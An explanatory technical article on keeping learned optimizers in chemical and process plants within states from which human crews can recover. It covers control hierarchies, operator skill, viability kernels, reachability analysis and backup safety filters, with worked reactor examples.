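# Keeping process optimizers inside states from which human operators can recover the plant

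## What it means for a crew to be able to recover a plant

A process plant, such as a refinery, a chemical works, a boiler house or a large cooling system, makes its product by keeping temperatures, pressures, levels, flows and compositions near chosen values. The plant's operating state is the full set of these quantities' actual values at one moment. Automatic controllers make most of the minute-to-minute adjustments. A small crew in a control room watches the controllers, changes their targets and deals with whatever they cannot handle. Some plants have added a learned optimizer, which is software trained on plant data or on a simulator to choose targets or valve positions that improve cost, yield or energy use. One such system ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for almost a year before the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, officially adopted it, according to a joint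 announcement with the supplier, Yokogawa (2023).

Recovering a plant means bringing it from its current state to a safe one, which is a normal, standby or shutdown condition that the crew can hold and verify with the available instruments. An optimizer can find states that score well on its objective but that the crew has rarely or never handled. Whether people could recover the plant from such a state is a separate question from whether the state breaks any limit.

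### The layers of control

Valve loops are the lowest layer of the control system. Each loop measures one quantity, compares it with a setpoint (its target value) and adjusts a valve or a motor speed to reduce the difference, called the error. If the level in a tank falls below its setpoint, the loop closes the outlet valve a little. Most loops use PID control, which calculates the correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

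In the trade magazine Control Global (2011), the control engineer Sigurd Skogestad wrote that a chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and loops, and he sorted the layers of control by time scale. Valve loops act within seconds. Above them, a supervisory layer works over minutes, often by model predictive control. This method uses a model of the plant to forecast the effect of several moves at once and picks moves that keep the forecast inside the limits. About once an hour, a real-time optimizer above that layer recalculates which steady state costs least. Site-wide optimization runs by the day and scheduling by the week. Each layer's decisions become setpoints for the layer below.

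Machine learning can replace either the real-time optimizer or the predictive controller in this hierarchy, as *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes. Switching off a learned optimizer leaves the predictive controller and the valve loops in place. If the learned part replaced the predictive controller, the crew also loses the layer that handled several limits together when they switch it off, unless the engineers kept the old controller in reserve.

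Most plants also have a historian, a database that stores past measurements and control actions. Engineers train learned optimizers on this data, which is usually the best evidence of which states the plant has run in.

The safety shutdown system is separate from all these layers. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes ordinary control within normal operating limits from protection at the wider safe operating limits. Beyond the safe limits, a predetermined action or a shutdown must follow. A trip might close the feed valve when reactor pressure passes a fixed value, whatever the optimizer has requested. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from The 61508 Association, an industry group concerned with functional safety, lists the reasons for keeping the two systems separate. A fault in the control system should not also disable the protection, and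 engineers should be able to change, test and secure each system without disturbing the other. It adds that engineers change control software far more often than safety logic. Retraining a learned optimizer every few months presumably widens that difference.

A crew's ability to recover the plant matters even when a good shutdown system can always trip it. A shutdown forfeits production and takes the plant through the shutdown and startup transients in which process-safety incidents concentrate, as Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. In most plants, operators are still responsible for handling the wide range of abnormal conditions between normal control and a trip.

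### Why the best operating point sits against a limit

An optimizer minimizes a cost, typically the price of feed and energy minus the value of the products, subject to constraints, which are the minimum and maximum values that equipment, product quality, safety or environmental rules allow. If the cost keeps falling as the feed rate rises, the cheapest operating point is where a constraint stops the increase. In a fully linear problem with *n* adjustable variables, if there is a finite optimum and the limits form corners, there is an optimum at a corner where *n* constraints bind at once. A constraint is active if the plant should operate exactly at it for economic reasons. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) treats finding and holding active constraints as usually the most important part of economic operation.

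His example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid in the stream from a well. Opening the feed valve raises production, but it also lowers the pressure in the well, which must stay above 170 bar to avoid damaging the reservoir, and sends more gas to the compressor that holds the vessel at 70 bar. Production is greatest when either the well pressure falls to 170 bar or the compressor reaches full speed. At full speed, the compressor can't handle any more gas, so if more arrives, pressure in the vessel rises until an operator or an automatic system cuts the feed. The most profitable state therefore leaves fewer possible adjustments, and a crew taking over there has to know which one remains.

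Some variables have their best value in the middle of their range rather than at a limit, and the cost curve around that value is usually fairly flat. A small step away from a smooth minimum raises cost in proportion to the square of the step, while a step back from an active constraint raises it in proportion to the step itself. Engineers call the distance from the constraint the back-off. They keep some back-off because disturbances would otherwise push the plant past the constraint, but they try to keep it small because all of it adds to the cost.

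A second difficulty is that conditions that are familiar separately can cause trouble in combination. A distillation column may have often run at a high feed rate and often at low pressure, but not both together. Low pressure makes the vapour less dense, so the same mass of it moves faster. With a high feed rate as well, the vapour may hold liquid up on the trays until the column floods. An operator who checked the feed rate and the pressure one at a time would find each of them ordinary.

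Such gaps are hard to avoid. Ten variables, each sorted only into low, middle and high, give 59,049 combinations, while a year has 8,760 hours. Even if every hour had a different combination, a year of hourly records would cover less than 15 percent of them. Actual coverage is probably much lower, because operators habitually move variables together and return to settings that worked. A learned optimizer does not follow these patterns unless its designers build them in or it learns them from its training data. It may find profitable combinations in the gaps, and some of them will be perfectly good.

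### What the crew inherits

Suppose the optimizer has held a plant at such a point for three weeks. Then its server stops, an engineer switches it off for maintenance, or the operators stop trusting it after it makes a move they cannot explain. In each case, the crew has to take over the plant in the state the optimizer left it.

When an optimizer that sends setpoints stops, the valve loops normally keep holding the last ones they received, so the plant may not change sharply in the first minute. But nothing is adjusting those setpoints as the feed, the weather or the fouling of a heat exchanger changes. The crew also can't quickly change the heat stored in a furnace, the liquid in the vessels, or a composition that takes hours to work its way through a column. And the crew may not know why the optimizer chose this state, which makes it hard to judge which setpoint can safely move first.

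The crew can then hold the plant where it is, move it to a state they know, put it on standby or shut it down. All but the first take the plant through intermediate states, which can be worse than the one it started in. For example, if one column's hot product heats a second column, cutting feed to the first also reduces the heat supplied to the second. Crews are also unlikely to take over at random times. A failed sensor that misleads the optimizer may also mislead the crew, and people are most likely to distrust the software when the plant is already behaving oddly.

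### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A state is *within limits* if every variable is inside its permitted range at that moment. The gas-liquid separator is within limits when its vessel is at 70 bar, its well pressure is above 170 bar and its compressor is at full speed. It is still within limits a few seconds after the gas flow begins to rise. Whether a state is within limits doesn't depend on what happens in the next ten minutes.

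A state is *holdable by some controller* if some allowed sequence of actions would keep the plant within its limits from then on. Mathematicians call the set of all such states the viability kernel. A plant can be within all its limits even when no action would keep it there. For example, a reactor might be ten degrees below its temperature limit, but with its cooling valve already wide open and so much unreacted material inside that stopping the feed would no longer prevent a runaway.

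Whether a plant keeps running through an upset depends heavily on its controller. Alhazmi tested several controllers on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated plant modelled on an industrial one. Basic valve-loop control let reactor pressure reach the trip point in 15 of 39 episodes. A better-equipped controller, which could correct compositions and cut production as a limit approached, kept the plant running in all 39, as did a large language model restricted to a short list of checked actions. Even a scripted rule table avoided the trip in the 15 episodes where basic control had failed. In those 15 episodes, the language model ran the reactant feed about 19 percent lower than the better-equipped controller did and kept only a slightly wider pressure margin, so controllers also differ in how far they cut feed to keep a plant running. The simulation shows that the upsets were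 survivable for as long as each run lasted, but no human crew took part, so it doesn't show how well one would have done.

A state is *recoverable by this crew* if a stated group of people, with their real displays, delays and procedures, would return the plant to a safe state with a stated probability. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001), a contractors' study for HSE, gives a yes-or-no test of whether staff can detect, diagnose and recover from an incident in time. One branch of the test compares the longest time an operator spends away from the control room with the shortest time in which a situation could become unrecoverable. Suppose a vessel will overflow nine minutes after its outlet pump stops, and the only control-room operator is sometimes in the field for fifteen minutes. The state is holdable, because an automatic controller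 could cut the inflow within seconds, but it is not recoverable by that operator unless a dependable pager or a second person covers the absence.

The definition includes a probability because crews sometimes fail even when they have enough time. HSE's *Control systems* gives one failure in ten demands as the usual assumption for an operator who must take a correct action in a well-designed system, and one in a hundred as the best that exceptional care may achieve. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets a threshold at the same factor of ten. If an alarm and the human response to it are claimed to cut risk by more than that, they count as a safety instrumented system, which carries heavier obligations. These planning figures are for defined tasks and would be optimistic for a crew working out what to do in a state it has never seen.

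People can sometimes do things the controller cannot, such as walking out and opening a bypass valve by hand, so a crew can recover the plant from some states outside the holdable set.

A state is *familiar to this crew* if its members have run the plant there and remember how it behaves. A state can be unfamiliar even when every value is within limits. For example, a cooling plant may run three chillers at low load with unusually warm condenser water, a combination no one on the shift has seen. That crew could probably still recover the plant, since large volumes of chilled water change temperature slowly and returning to the old settings takes only a few steps. Familiarity with a state also doesn't guarantee that a crew can recover the plant from it. Operators who have run a column close to flooding for ten years without trouble know that state well, but may never have had to recover the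 column after a pump failure.

Familiarity with a plant also belongs to individual operators. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how, in 2022, operators at one of the plant's purification towers were still repeatedly adjusting valves to keep the level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. They knew the tower's behaviour from controlling it themselves. Someone who joins after a learned controller has taken over that work watches it being done instead of doing it.

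### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why watching a process is a poor substitute for controlling it. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations, but the automation removes the practice needed to handle them. Manual skills fade without use, though it would take long-term observation to establish how fast, and operators learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge's last irony was that the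 most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The paper is a short argument based on earlier studies and does not measure how often takeovers fail, but it gives a reason to expect that an optimizer that works well for years will leave its crew less able to run the plant without it.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

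Mathematical analysis can prove whether some controller could hold a state. The proof covers only the disturbances and actions included in the model, and it applies to the plant only as far as the model represents it accurately. Operating records are the most direct evidence of familiarity. A process historian can show where the plant has run and for how long, but a quiet month at some operating point is no evidence that a crew could have coped with a failure there.

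Timing and task analysis is most useful for ruling out states from which a crew could not recover the plant. If the necessary steps take twelve minutes and only eight are available, the crew cannot recover it. Even if the steps take six minutes, people may still misread the situation. Simulator experiments come closest to measuring recoverability itself, because real operators try to recover a simulated plant and an observer counts how many succeed. But as Bainbridge had already pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. An accident investigation can establish that a particular crew did not recover a particular plant, and often why, but it cannot give a recovery rate because successful recoveries are seldom investigated.

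Standards and law set what owners must define, document and act on, but complying with them does not prove that a crew will succeed. Reports from running plants can show that a learned optimizer worked under real conditions for a given time, but most come from the companies that sell or bought the system, and a trouble-free run may include no takeover. Economic calculations estimate the cost of keeping the optimizer away from a set of operating states, not whether those states are dangerous. Only long-term observation can show whether a crew that could recover the plant in the optimizer's first year can still do so in the fifth, after retirements, equipment changes and several thousand hours of watching the optimizer run.

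## Mathematical analysis: which states can be held within limits

Given a model of the plant, its limits and the range of each valve or motor, an engineer can in principle calculate the states from which some controller could keep the plant within those limits. For a model with one variable, the calculation takes a few lines.

### A reactor with one variable

Consider a reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Let x be the difference between its temperature and its normal operating temperature, in kelvin (a difference of 1 K equals one degree Celsius). Suppose that

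dx/dt = ax + u

with a = 0.1 per minute. The term ax is there because a hotter mixture reacts faster, and in this reactor the extra heat exceeds the extra loss to the surroundings. The controller chooses u, the heating or cooling, which can change the temperature by at most U = 1 K per minute in either direction. The limit on x is 15 K either way.

If the reactor is too hot, the strongest response is full cooling, u = −1, which gives dx/dt = 0.1x − 1. The two terms cancel at x = 10. Above 10 K the temperature keeps rising even under full cooling, and rises faster under anything weaker. Below 10 K the controller can hold the temperature still by setting u = −ax, which is within its range. Similarly, below −10 K the reaction dies down faster than full heating can make up for. A controller can therefore hold only the states within U/a = 10 K of normal, and this interval is the viability kernel.

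A reactor between 10 and 15 K is within the limit, but no controller can keep it there. Even under full cooling, a reactor that starts at x₀ follows x(t) = 10 + (x₀ − 10)e^(0.1t). It reaches the limit in a little over nine minutes from 12 K and in 23 minutes from 10.5 K. An optimizer constrained only by the 15 K limit could therefore take the reactor to 12 K, which appears to leave a 3 K margin, even though the reactor is then certain to exceed the limit.

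### The kernel, the reachable set and the capture basin

The model of the plant is dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the list of the plant's n variables and u is the control action. Let L be the set of states within limits and S the set of safe target states. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and u(·) is a plan of control actions over time, each within the allowed range.

The viability kernel is

Viab(L) = {x₀ ∈ L : ∃ u(·) such that x(t) ∈ L for all t ≥ 0}

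This is the set of holdable states, written in symbols. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses an equivalent definition, the largest control-invariant set inside the limits. A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some plan keeps the plant in the set.

The backward reachable set is

Reach_t(S) = {x₀ : ∃ u(·) such that x(t) ∈ S}

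These are the states from which some plan puts the plant in S exactly t minutes later, whether or not the plant stays within limits on the way.

The capture basin adds that requirement:

Capt(L, S) = {x₀ ∈ L : ∃ u(·) and a finite T such that x(T) ∈ S and x(t) ∈ L for 0 ≤ t ≤ T}

The capture basin matches recovery more closely than the kernel does, because recovering a plant means bringing it to a safe state. For the reactor, let S be the states within 1 K of normal. At exactly 10 K above normal, full cooling can hold the temperature steady forever but can never lower it. From 9 K above normal, the controller can reach S in 22 minutes. If the reactor has to return to S within ten minutes, the capture basin extends only 6.7 K either side of normal.

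Computer programs usually calculate the kernel for a finite period, which makes it larger than the kernel for unlimited time. Over five minutes, the reactor's kernel extends to 13 K, because a reactor starting there has not yet reached 15 K when the period ends. Over thirty minutes, it extends to 10.2 K. A claim that a state is viable therefore means little without the period. If the period is shorter than the plant's slowest runaway, the kernel will include states from which the plant can no longer be kept within its limits.

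### Calculating the kernel on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi methods assign each state a number that shows whether it is viable and by what margin. They start with a function m(x) that is positive inside the limits and negative outside, such as 15 − |x| for the reactor. They then define V(x) as the smallest value of m that the plant will reach from x under the best possible control. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) sets up the problem this way. The kernel is the set of states where V is zero or more.

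To find V, a program lays a grid over the operating space and gives each grid point its present margin, m(x). It then works backwards in time. At each point it tries the allowed actions, looks up the value of the state to which each leads one step later, and keeps the best. The new value is the smaller of that number and the present margin:

V_new(x) = min{m(x), max over u of V_old(state one step later)}

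The program repeats this until the values stop changing or the period is complete. For the reactor at 12 K, V starts at 3, then falls to 1.7 when the calculation covers five minutes and to −0.4 when it covers ten. At 8 K, V stays at 7 however long the period is, because full cooling starts to lower the temperature immediately, which makes the first moment the worst.

As the steps shrink, the rule becomes a partial differential equation:

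min{m(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u)} = 0

Here ∇V lists how fast V changes with each variable. Either the present margin is the smallest the plant will have, or V stays constant along the best path. The solution also gives the action to take in each state, and some backup controllers use it to override another controller only when V is close to zero.

The difficulty is that a grid with N points for each of n variables has Nⁿ points. This is trivial for a two-variable plant. In *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets*, Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues (2012) ran a grid method on a four-variable model of a Boeing 747 in cruise, with 45 points per variable. The computation covered 4.1 million points and took 5.4 hours. Seven variables at the same resolution would need 374 billion points and, if time rose only in proportion, about 56 years on the same computer.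 Faster computers only partly offset this growth, because at this resolution every two additional variables multiply the work by about 2,000.

The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) concluded that direct use of the method is intractable in most cases for this reason. A dissertation on robots, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), still describes grid methods as impractical in real time and generally reserved for offline analysis. Working offline is less of a handicap for a process plant. A robot has to recalculate whenever it discovers an obstacle, while a plant's limits seldom change during a shift. A calculation that runs overnight could therefore be good enough for a plant, but the number of variables still limits the use of the method.

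### Approximating the kernel with simple shapes

Kaynama and colleagues avoided the grid by building the kernel out of reachable sets, for which fast algorithms already existed. For a plant that moves in discrete steps, the recipe is

L₀ = L, and then L_(k+1) = L ∩ Reach₁(L_k)

The algorithm starts with every state within limits. It keeps only those from which the plant can reach a state in the set in one step, then repeats this with the states that remain. In the reactor, with steps of one minute, the edge of the set moves in from 15 K to 11.8 K after ten steps and 10.2 K after thirty. If time is continuous, the plant might cross a limit between two steps and come back. To rule this out, the algorithm first tightens the limits by the greatest distance the plant could travel in one step.

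Each set needs a shape that a computer can store in little memory. Kaynama and colleagues used ellipsoids, the many-dimensional version of ovals. The overlap of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid, so at every step their algorithm replaces it with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. Each replacement loses some viable states but never adds one that cannot be held. Underestimating is the right way to err, because an overestimate would include states from which the plant is already bound to break a limit.

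The part of the kernel that the method misses can be small. In a simple two-variable test, it fell from 8.7 percent of the grid points to 2.4 percent when the researchers divided the period into 377 steps instead of 13. On the four-variable aircraft model, the method took about ten minutes, compared with 5.4 hours for the grid computation.

Their largest example was a model of a patient under anaesthesia. A pump infuses rocuronium, a muscle relaxant, and the drug's effect has to stay near a target throughout a 30-minute operation. The model has seven variables and covers the operation in 90 steps of 20 seconds. In 986 seconds, the program found a set of starting states from which some infusion plan would keep the effect in range throughout. It searched in 30 randomly chosen directions, 15 of which gave an empty result. The repeated trimming may have removed viable states in those directions,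 so an empty result does not prove that none exist. The algorithm also requires a linear model, in which effects are proportional to causes, and the researchers warned that it can be excessively conservative over long periods. The example shows that seven variables are feasible for a linear model, but a reactor is much less linear than the anaesthesia model because its reaction rate rises steeply with temperature.

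Ghaniee Zarch, Puig and colleagues (2021), in *Process Performance Verification Using Viability Theory*, applied the same method to nonlinear process equipment. They rewrote each model in a form that is linear at any one moment, with coefficients that vary with the measured state. They stored the sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set {c + Hz}, where c is its centre, the columns of H are line segments, and each entry of z runs from −1 to 1. With two segments it is a parallelogram. To compute where a zonotope moves in one step, the program only has to multiply c and H by matrices and add columns to H, so the amount of computation grows slowly with the number of variables. Each step adds columns, however, so the program has to merge some of them.

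The first plant was a pair of water tanks, one draining into the other. Its two variables were the water levels, each limited to between 0 and 30 cm. The viability kernel covered nearly the whole range, as expected for tanks that drain by themselves. The capture basin for bringing the lower tank's level to about 5 cm within five seconds was smaller. A simulation that started inside this basin took about ten seconds because its controller was not the best one. A state is in the capture basin if some plan can reach the target in time, but the installed controller may not follow that plan.

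The researchers' second plant neutralized acid in a 2.5-litre tank and had three variables. In simulation, the plant stayed within the kernel and reached its target region, but it eventually left the kernel when they applied inputs outside the range they had assumed. Changing the time step from one second to five made little difference to the sets.

Two features of the method limit what these results prove. The formula for overlapping zonotopes gives a shape that contains the true overlap, so the computed set can include states that are not viable. The definition of the capture basin also accepts a state if some input and some disturbance together bring the plant to its target, so a state can qualify only because the disturbance is favorable. This matters little for the small disturbances in the tank example, but it would matter in a plant with large upsets. A set that is too large is still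 useful because no controller can hold a state outside it. An engineer with both an inner and an outer approximation would know which states are proven holdable, which are proven lost, and how wide the uncertain band between them is.

### Dynamic safe sets: what one particular controller can hold

The viability kernel assumes the best possible controller, but a plant has a specific one, usually with fixed tuning. In *Safety-centered process control design based on dynamic safe set*, Venkidasalapathy, Kravaris and Mannan (2019) defined the dynamic safe set as the states that the installed controller can hold within limits against every disturbance in a stated range. The set is invariant, meaning that a plant under that controller never leaves it once inside. They also defined a dynamic safety margin, the shortest distance from the operating point to the edge of the set. To compare concentrations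 with temperatures, they scaled each by its effect on the reaction rate.

Their example used the chemistry of T2 Laboratories, an American plant where a reactor exploded in 2007 and killed four people. They modelled the reactor as a continuous stirred tank with two variables, concentration and temperature. The temperature limit was 480 K, above which a second reaction becomes significant and can run away. The feed temperature could be anywhere between 405 and 430 K. A proportional controller ran the reactor, adding cooling in proportion to the temperature error. The researchers also counted it as a violation if the controller called for more cooling than the equipment could supply.

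With a cooling capacity of 70 kJ per square metre per kelvin per hour, the margins were as follows.

| Operating temperature | Distance to the 480 K limit | Margin with the gentlest tuning | Margin with the most aggressive tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 K | 30 K | 1.5 K | 0.5 K |
| 455 K | 25 K | 2.0 K | 0.7 K |
| 460 K | 20 K | 2.3 K | 0.8 K |
| 465 K | 15 K | 2.6 K | 0.9 K |

The hottest operating point has the largest margin, even though it is closest to the temperature limit. At lower temperatures the reactor needs more cooling to hold steady, which leaves less in reserve for an upset. An engineer who judged safety by distance from the temperature limit would rank these four points in exactly the wrong order, at least for this model.

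Cooling capacity mattered as much. With 55 units instead of 70 and the gentlest tuning, the set was empty at 450 and 455 K when the calculation included the feed disturbances, but not when it omitted them. With 100 units, the margin at 465 K rose to 3.8 K, the largest in the study.

The one-variable reactor shows why aggressive tuning shrinks the dynamic safe set. A proportional controller, u = −kx, demands all of the available cooling, 1 K per minute, at x = 1/k. This limit is 5 K with k = 0.2 and 2 K with k = 0.5, while the viability kernel extends to 10 K in both cases. If the controller may run at full cooling for a while, it can still bring the reactor back from anywhere below 10 K. The reactor may therefore be recoverable even if the dynamic safe set is empty. An empty set can mean that this controller would sometimes run out of cooling, which Venkidasalapathy and colleagues treated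 as unacceptable because a sustained shortage could end in a runaway.

They calculated the sets from a linearized model, then checked some cases by simulating the full nonlinear model. At 465 K, a sudden shift of 2.58 K in reactor temperature together with a lasting 20 K rise in feed temperature broke neither limit. This supports the linearization near the operating point, but a few simulated upsets do not extend the proof to the nonlinear model.

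Large moves between operating points need a separate check. In one simulated upset, the reactor had to drop from 465 to 457 K while the feed was too hot. With the ordinary controller, cooling ran at its maximum for more than 15 hours. With an added device that moves the setpoint only as fast as the safe set allows, the reactor reached 457 K in 10 hours without a sustained shortage of cooling. A crew returning a plant to familiar settings must also choose how fast to move.

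### Stopping and restarting a plant

Often the safe state is standby, with no material or energy flowing. The crew will later have to restart the plant, which is much harder from some standby states than from others. Mercer and Baldea (2026), in *A Framework for Flexible Start/Stop Operation of Electrified Chemical Processes*, used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find standby states that make restarting easier. They did this because a plant that runs on electricity could save money by stopping when power is expensive.

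One analysis of restarting a plant worked backwards from normal operation to calculate every state from which the plant could get there in a given time. Restarting has separate phases, such as bringing the feed up and then correcting the composition, and these use different valves and connections. The analysis therefore calculated a set of states for each phase and required that the sets overlap. If no state can be both the end of one phase and the start of the next, the sequence does not work, even if each phase is feasible separately. The same test would apply to a recovery procedure with several steps.

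The test plant had a reactor, a separator and a recycle stream, but the model tracked only two variables, the compositions in the two vessels. Its only input was the share of the recycle stream that the plant purged. The program ran for six minutes. The fastest restart took 2.6 hours from a standby state in which both vessels held 90 percent unconverted reactant. Fewer standby states were suitable when less time was allowed for a restart.

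Mercer and Baldea assumed constant temperature and constant amounts of material and left out the energy balance. They acknowledged that this may not represent electrified plants well, since most of the electricity would probably go to heating. These simplifications are a serious limitation for studying recovery, because a plant on standby cools and its vessels drain. They demonstrated a method for analyzing which states can be held within limits, and named an industrial system with more variables as the next step.

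### Model error, faults and large plants

A proof that a state lies in the kernel is stronger than any number of successful simulations because it covers every moment of the chosen period and, in the robust versions, every combination of disturbances within the stated range. But the plant may differ from the model. Suppose the true value of a in the one-variable reactor is 0.12 per minute instead of 0.1. The hot edge of the real kernel is then at 8.3 K, and a reactor at 9 K, which the calculation had certified, will run away. If instead fouling halves the available cooling, the hot edge drops to 5 K.

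Faults left out of the model are harder to deal with because the calculation gives no indication of them. The T2 reactor exploded when it had too little cooling, but the disturbance in the 2019 study was a change in feed temperature, so its dynamic safe sets give no guarantee against the failure that caused the accident. The researchers suggested calculating further sets for failed sensors, valves and equipment. Ranjan and Kravaris (2024), in *Model-predictive fault-tolerant control of safety-critical processes based on dynamic safe set*, did part of this for an overheating feed. The safe region shrinks as the fault grows and may become empty under the normal controller alone. For each size of fault, they calculated in advance how long the plant would take to cross the boundary, which sets the latest time for a backup controller to step in.

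Robust analysis, the general way to handle model error and disturbances, requires one control plan that works for every disturbance in a range, as if an opponent chose the worst at each moment. If a disturbance can heat or cool the reactor by up to D = 0.3 K per minute, only 0.7 K per minute of cooling remains certain, and the kernel shrinks to (U − D)/a = 7 K. Bouhmady and Cherkaoui Dekkaki (2025), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Viability Analysis of Constrained Waste-to-Energy Systems under Adversarial Uncertainty*, applied this analysis to a plant that burns waste, assuming the worst possible waste deliveries. Their model had three variables (stored waste, processing capacity and accumulated energy) and a grid of a million points. The kernel shrank considerably as they widened the range of deliveries. Because of the variables chosen, the guarantee concerns planning and stockpiles.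 The model omits furnace temperature and steam pressure, which a control-room crew would watch.

The kernel shrinks quickly as it is made more robust. If the reactor's kernel must allow for a = 0.12, half the cooling and the 0.3 K disturbance together, its hot edge is at 1.7 K, a sixth of the original distance. The engineer has to decide which of these to include, as the mathematics does not determine which. None of the calculations includes a delay before someone acts, which would shrink the region further.

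Size is the remaining problem. The models in these studies have two to seven variables, and only the linear ones have more than three, whereas a full plant has hundreds. One way round this is to calculate with a simplified model and then tighten the limits by the most that the real system could deviate from it. A robot-planning method called FaSTrack does this, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes. For a process plant, a crude version would analyse one dangerous unit at a time, such as a reactor that can run away, and treat the rest of the plant's effects on it as a bounded disturbance. A plant-wide optimizer complicates this because it changes the feed, the cooling water and the neighbouring units together. The bound would have to cover every combination of changes the optimizer could make, and bounds taken from years of manual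 operation may be too narrow.

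## Mathematical analysis: filters that keep a way back to a safe state

Computing a full viability kernel is impractical for a plant with many variables. Stopping an optimizer from taking the plant too far requires only one trusted controller and a check, before each of the optimizer's moves, that this controller could still bring the plant back to a safe state afterward.

### Checking each move before it reaches the plant

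A safety filter sits between the optimizer and the plant. When the optimizer proposes an action, the filter uses a model to predict the resulting state. From that state it simulates the backup controller, a simple and trusted automatic controller, over a fixed period. The action passes if the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in the backup set, a small region in which the backup controller can hold the plant indefinitely. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The filter then repeats the calculation from the plant's new state.

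If an action fails the test, the plant is still in a state that passed one step earlier, so the backup path from that state is still available. This argument doesn't depend on how the optimizer chose its action, so it holds even for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

The one-variable reactor is an example of how the filter works. Here x is the temperature difference from normal, and the limit is 15 K. The backup set is the states within 2 K of normal. Outside this set, the backup controller applies full cooling or full heating. Inside it, the controller applies u = −0.5x, which shrinks any difference and so keeps the reactor in the set. The filter simulates ten minutes.

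If the reactor is 5 K above normal and the optimizer proposes a minute of full heating, the reactor would reach 6.6 K above normal. The filter accepts the action because the backup controller could return the reactor to the backup set in 8.5 minutes. If the reactor starts at 6 K above normal, the same action would take it to 7.7 K, and the return would take 12.4 minutes. The filter rejects the action, even though the temperature would still be more than 7 K below its limit.

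### The backup set and the implicit safe set

Let m(x) be the margin to the nearest limit, b(x) a function that is zero or more inside the backup set and negative outside, and φ(t, x) the state that the plant reaches after t minutes under the backup controller, starting from x. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, define the backup set as

B = {x : b(x) ≥ 0}

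where B must lie within the limits and the backup controller must keep the plant in B once it is there. The implicit safe set contains every state from which the backup controller reaches B in time T without breaking a limit:

C = {x : m(φ(t, x)) ≥ 0 for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0}

C is implicit because nobody has to write down its boundary. A computer checks whether a state belongs to C by simulating one path. Under the backup controller, a plant that starts in C stays in C, so C is also an invariant set.

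The backup control barrier function combines both requirements in one number:

H(x) = min{smallest m(φ(t, x)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, b(φ(T, x))}

A state is in C when H is zero or more. For the reactor, with b(x) = 2 − |x| and T = 10 minutes, H is 1.8 at 5 K, zero at 7.1 K and −2.6 at 8 K.

H also allows a gentler filter than one that accepts or rejects each action outright. This filter requires

dH/dt ≥ −αH

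for some positive constant α, so H may fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the optimizer's proposal. Far from the edge of C this is usually the proposal itself, and near the edge it moves towards what the backup controller would do. In practice, programs apply a version of the condition at a series of points along the predicted path, because H can change its slope abruptly.

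The filter needs no viability kernel because the engineer only has to prove that the small set B is invariant. B can lie close to a steady state, where a linear model is accurate and a simple feedback rule works. The simulation then extends the guarantee outwards from B, one path at a time, and only from states the plant is about to enter. The method that van Wijk and colleagues started from solves n + n² differential equations at each step for a model with n variables, n for the path and n² for how the path changes with its starting point. For ten variables that is 110 equations, while a grid with 45 points per variable would have 34 quadrillion points.

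In return, the filter excludes some states that could be held. The reactor's viability kernel extends to 10 K, but C reaches only 7.1 K when the backup controller has ten minutes and 8.9 K when it has twenty. A weaker backup controller shrinks C further, which leaves the optimizer fewer states to use. With the rule u = −0.2x, up to the limit of the cooling, C reaches only 5.4 K when the controller has ten minutes.

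Van Wijk and colleagues were designing for aircraft, where even 110 equations can be too many for a small onboard computer. They replaced the search for the closest action with a mixture of the optimizer's action and the backup controller's, using the smallest backup share that meets the condition on H. A formula gives this share directly. An older method set the share with a hand-tuned function, which made the control action oscillate at the edge of the safe region in their simulation. In a plant, such oscillation would wear out valves. They tested their method on a simple moving object and a model of a fixed-wing aircraft.

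### Enlarging the region that the filter allows

Two studies from 2026 tried to enlarge the safe set by improving the backup. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) expressed each requirement, such as staying within limits or ending in the old backup set, as a polynomial that had to be a sum of squares. Such a polynomial can never be negative, and standard software can search for this form. A solution proves the requirement for every state in a region at once, without a grid. The region becomes the new backup set, with a new controller outside the old set and the original controller inside it.

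The researchers tested the method on a moving object with two variables and on a simplified quadrotor (a four-propeller drone) with four. They described the resulting safe sets as "noticeably larger" but gave no percentage. The filter also let the ordinary controller run longer before intervening. The search can settle on a solution that is only locally best. The method also needs a polynomial model, so the researchers had to approximate the sine in the quadrotor's equations. A chemical reactor would need a similar approximation, because its reaction rate depends on an exponential of temperature.

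Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained the backup controller with reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, using a score. The score was βᴺ, with β between 0 and 1, if the controller reached the backup set safely in N steps, and zero if it broke a limit or never arrived. The best strategy is therefore to arrive safely in as few steps as possible. Only the small backup set and its linear controller need a proof, because the filter simulates the trained network's path each time and rejects any path that fails.

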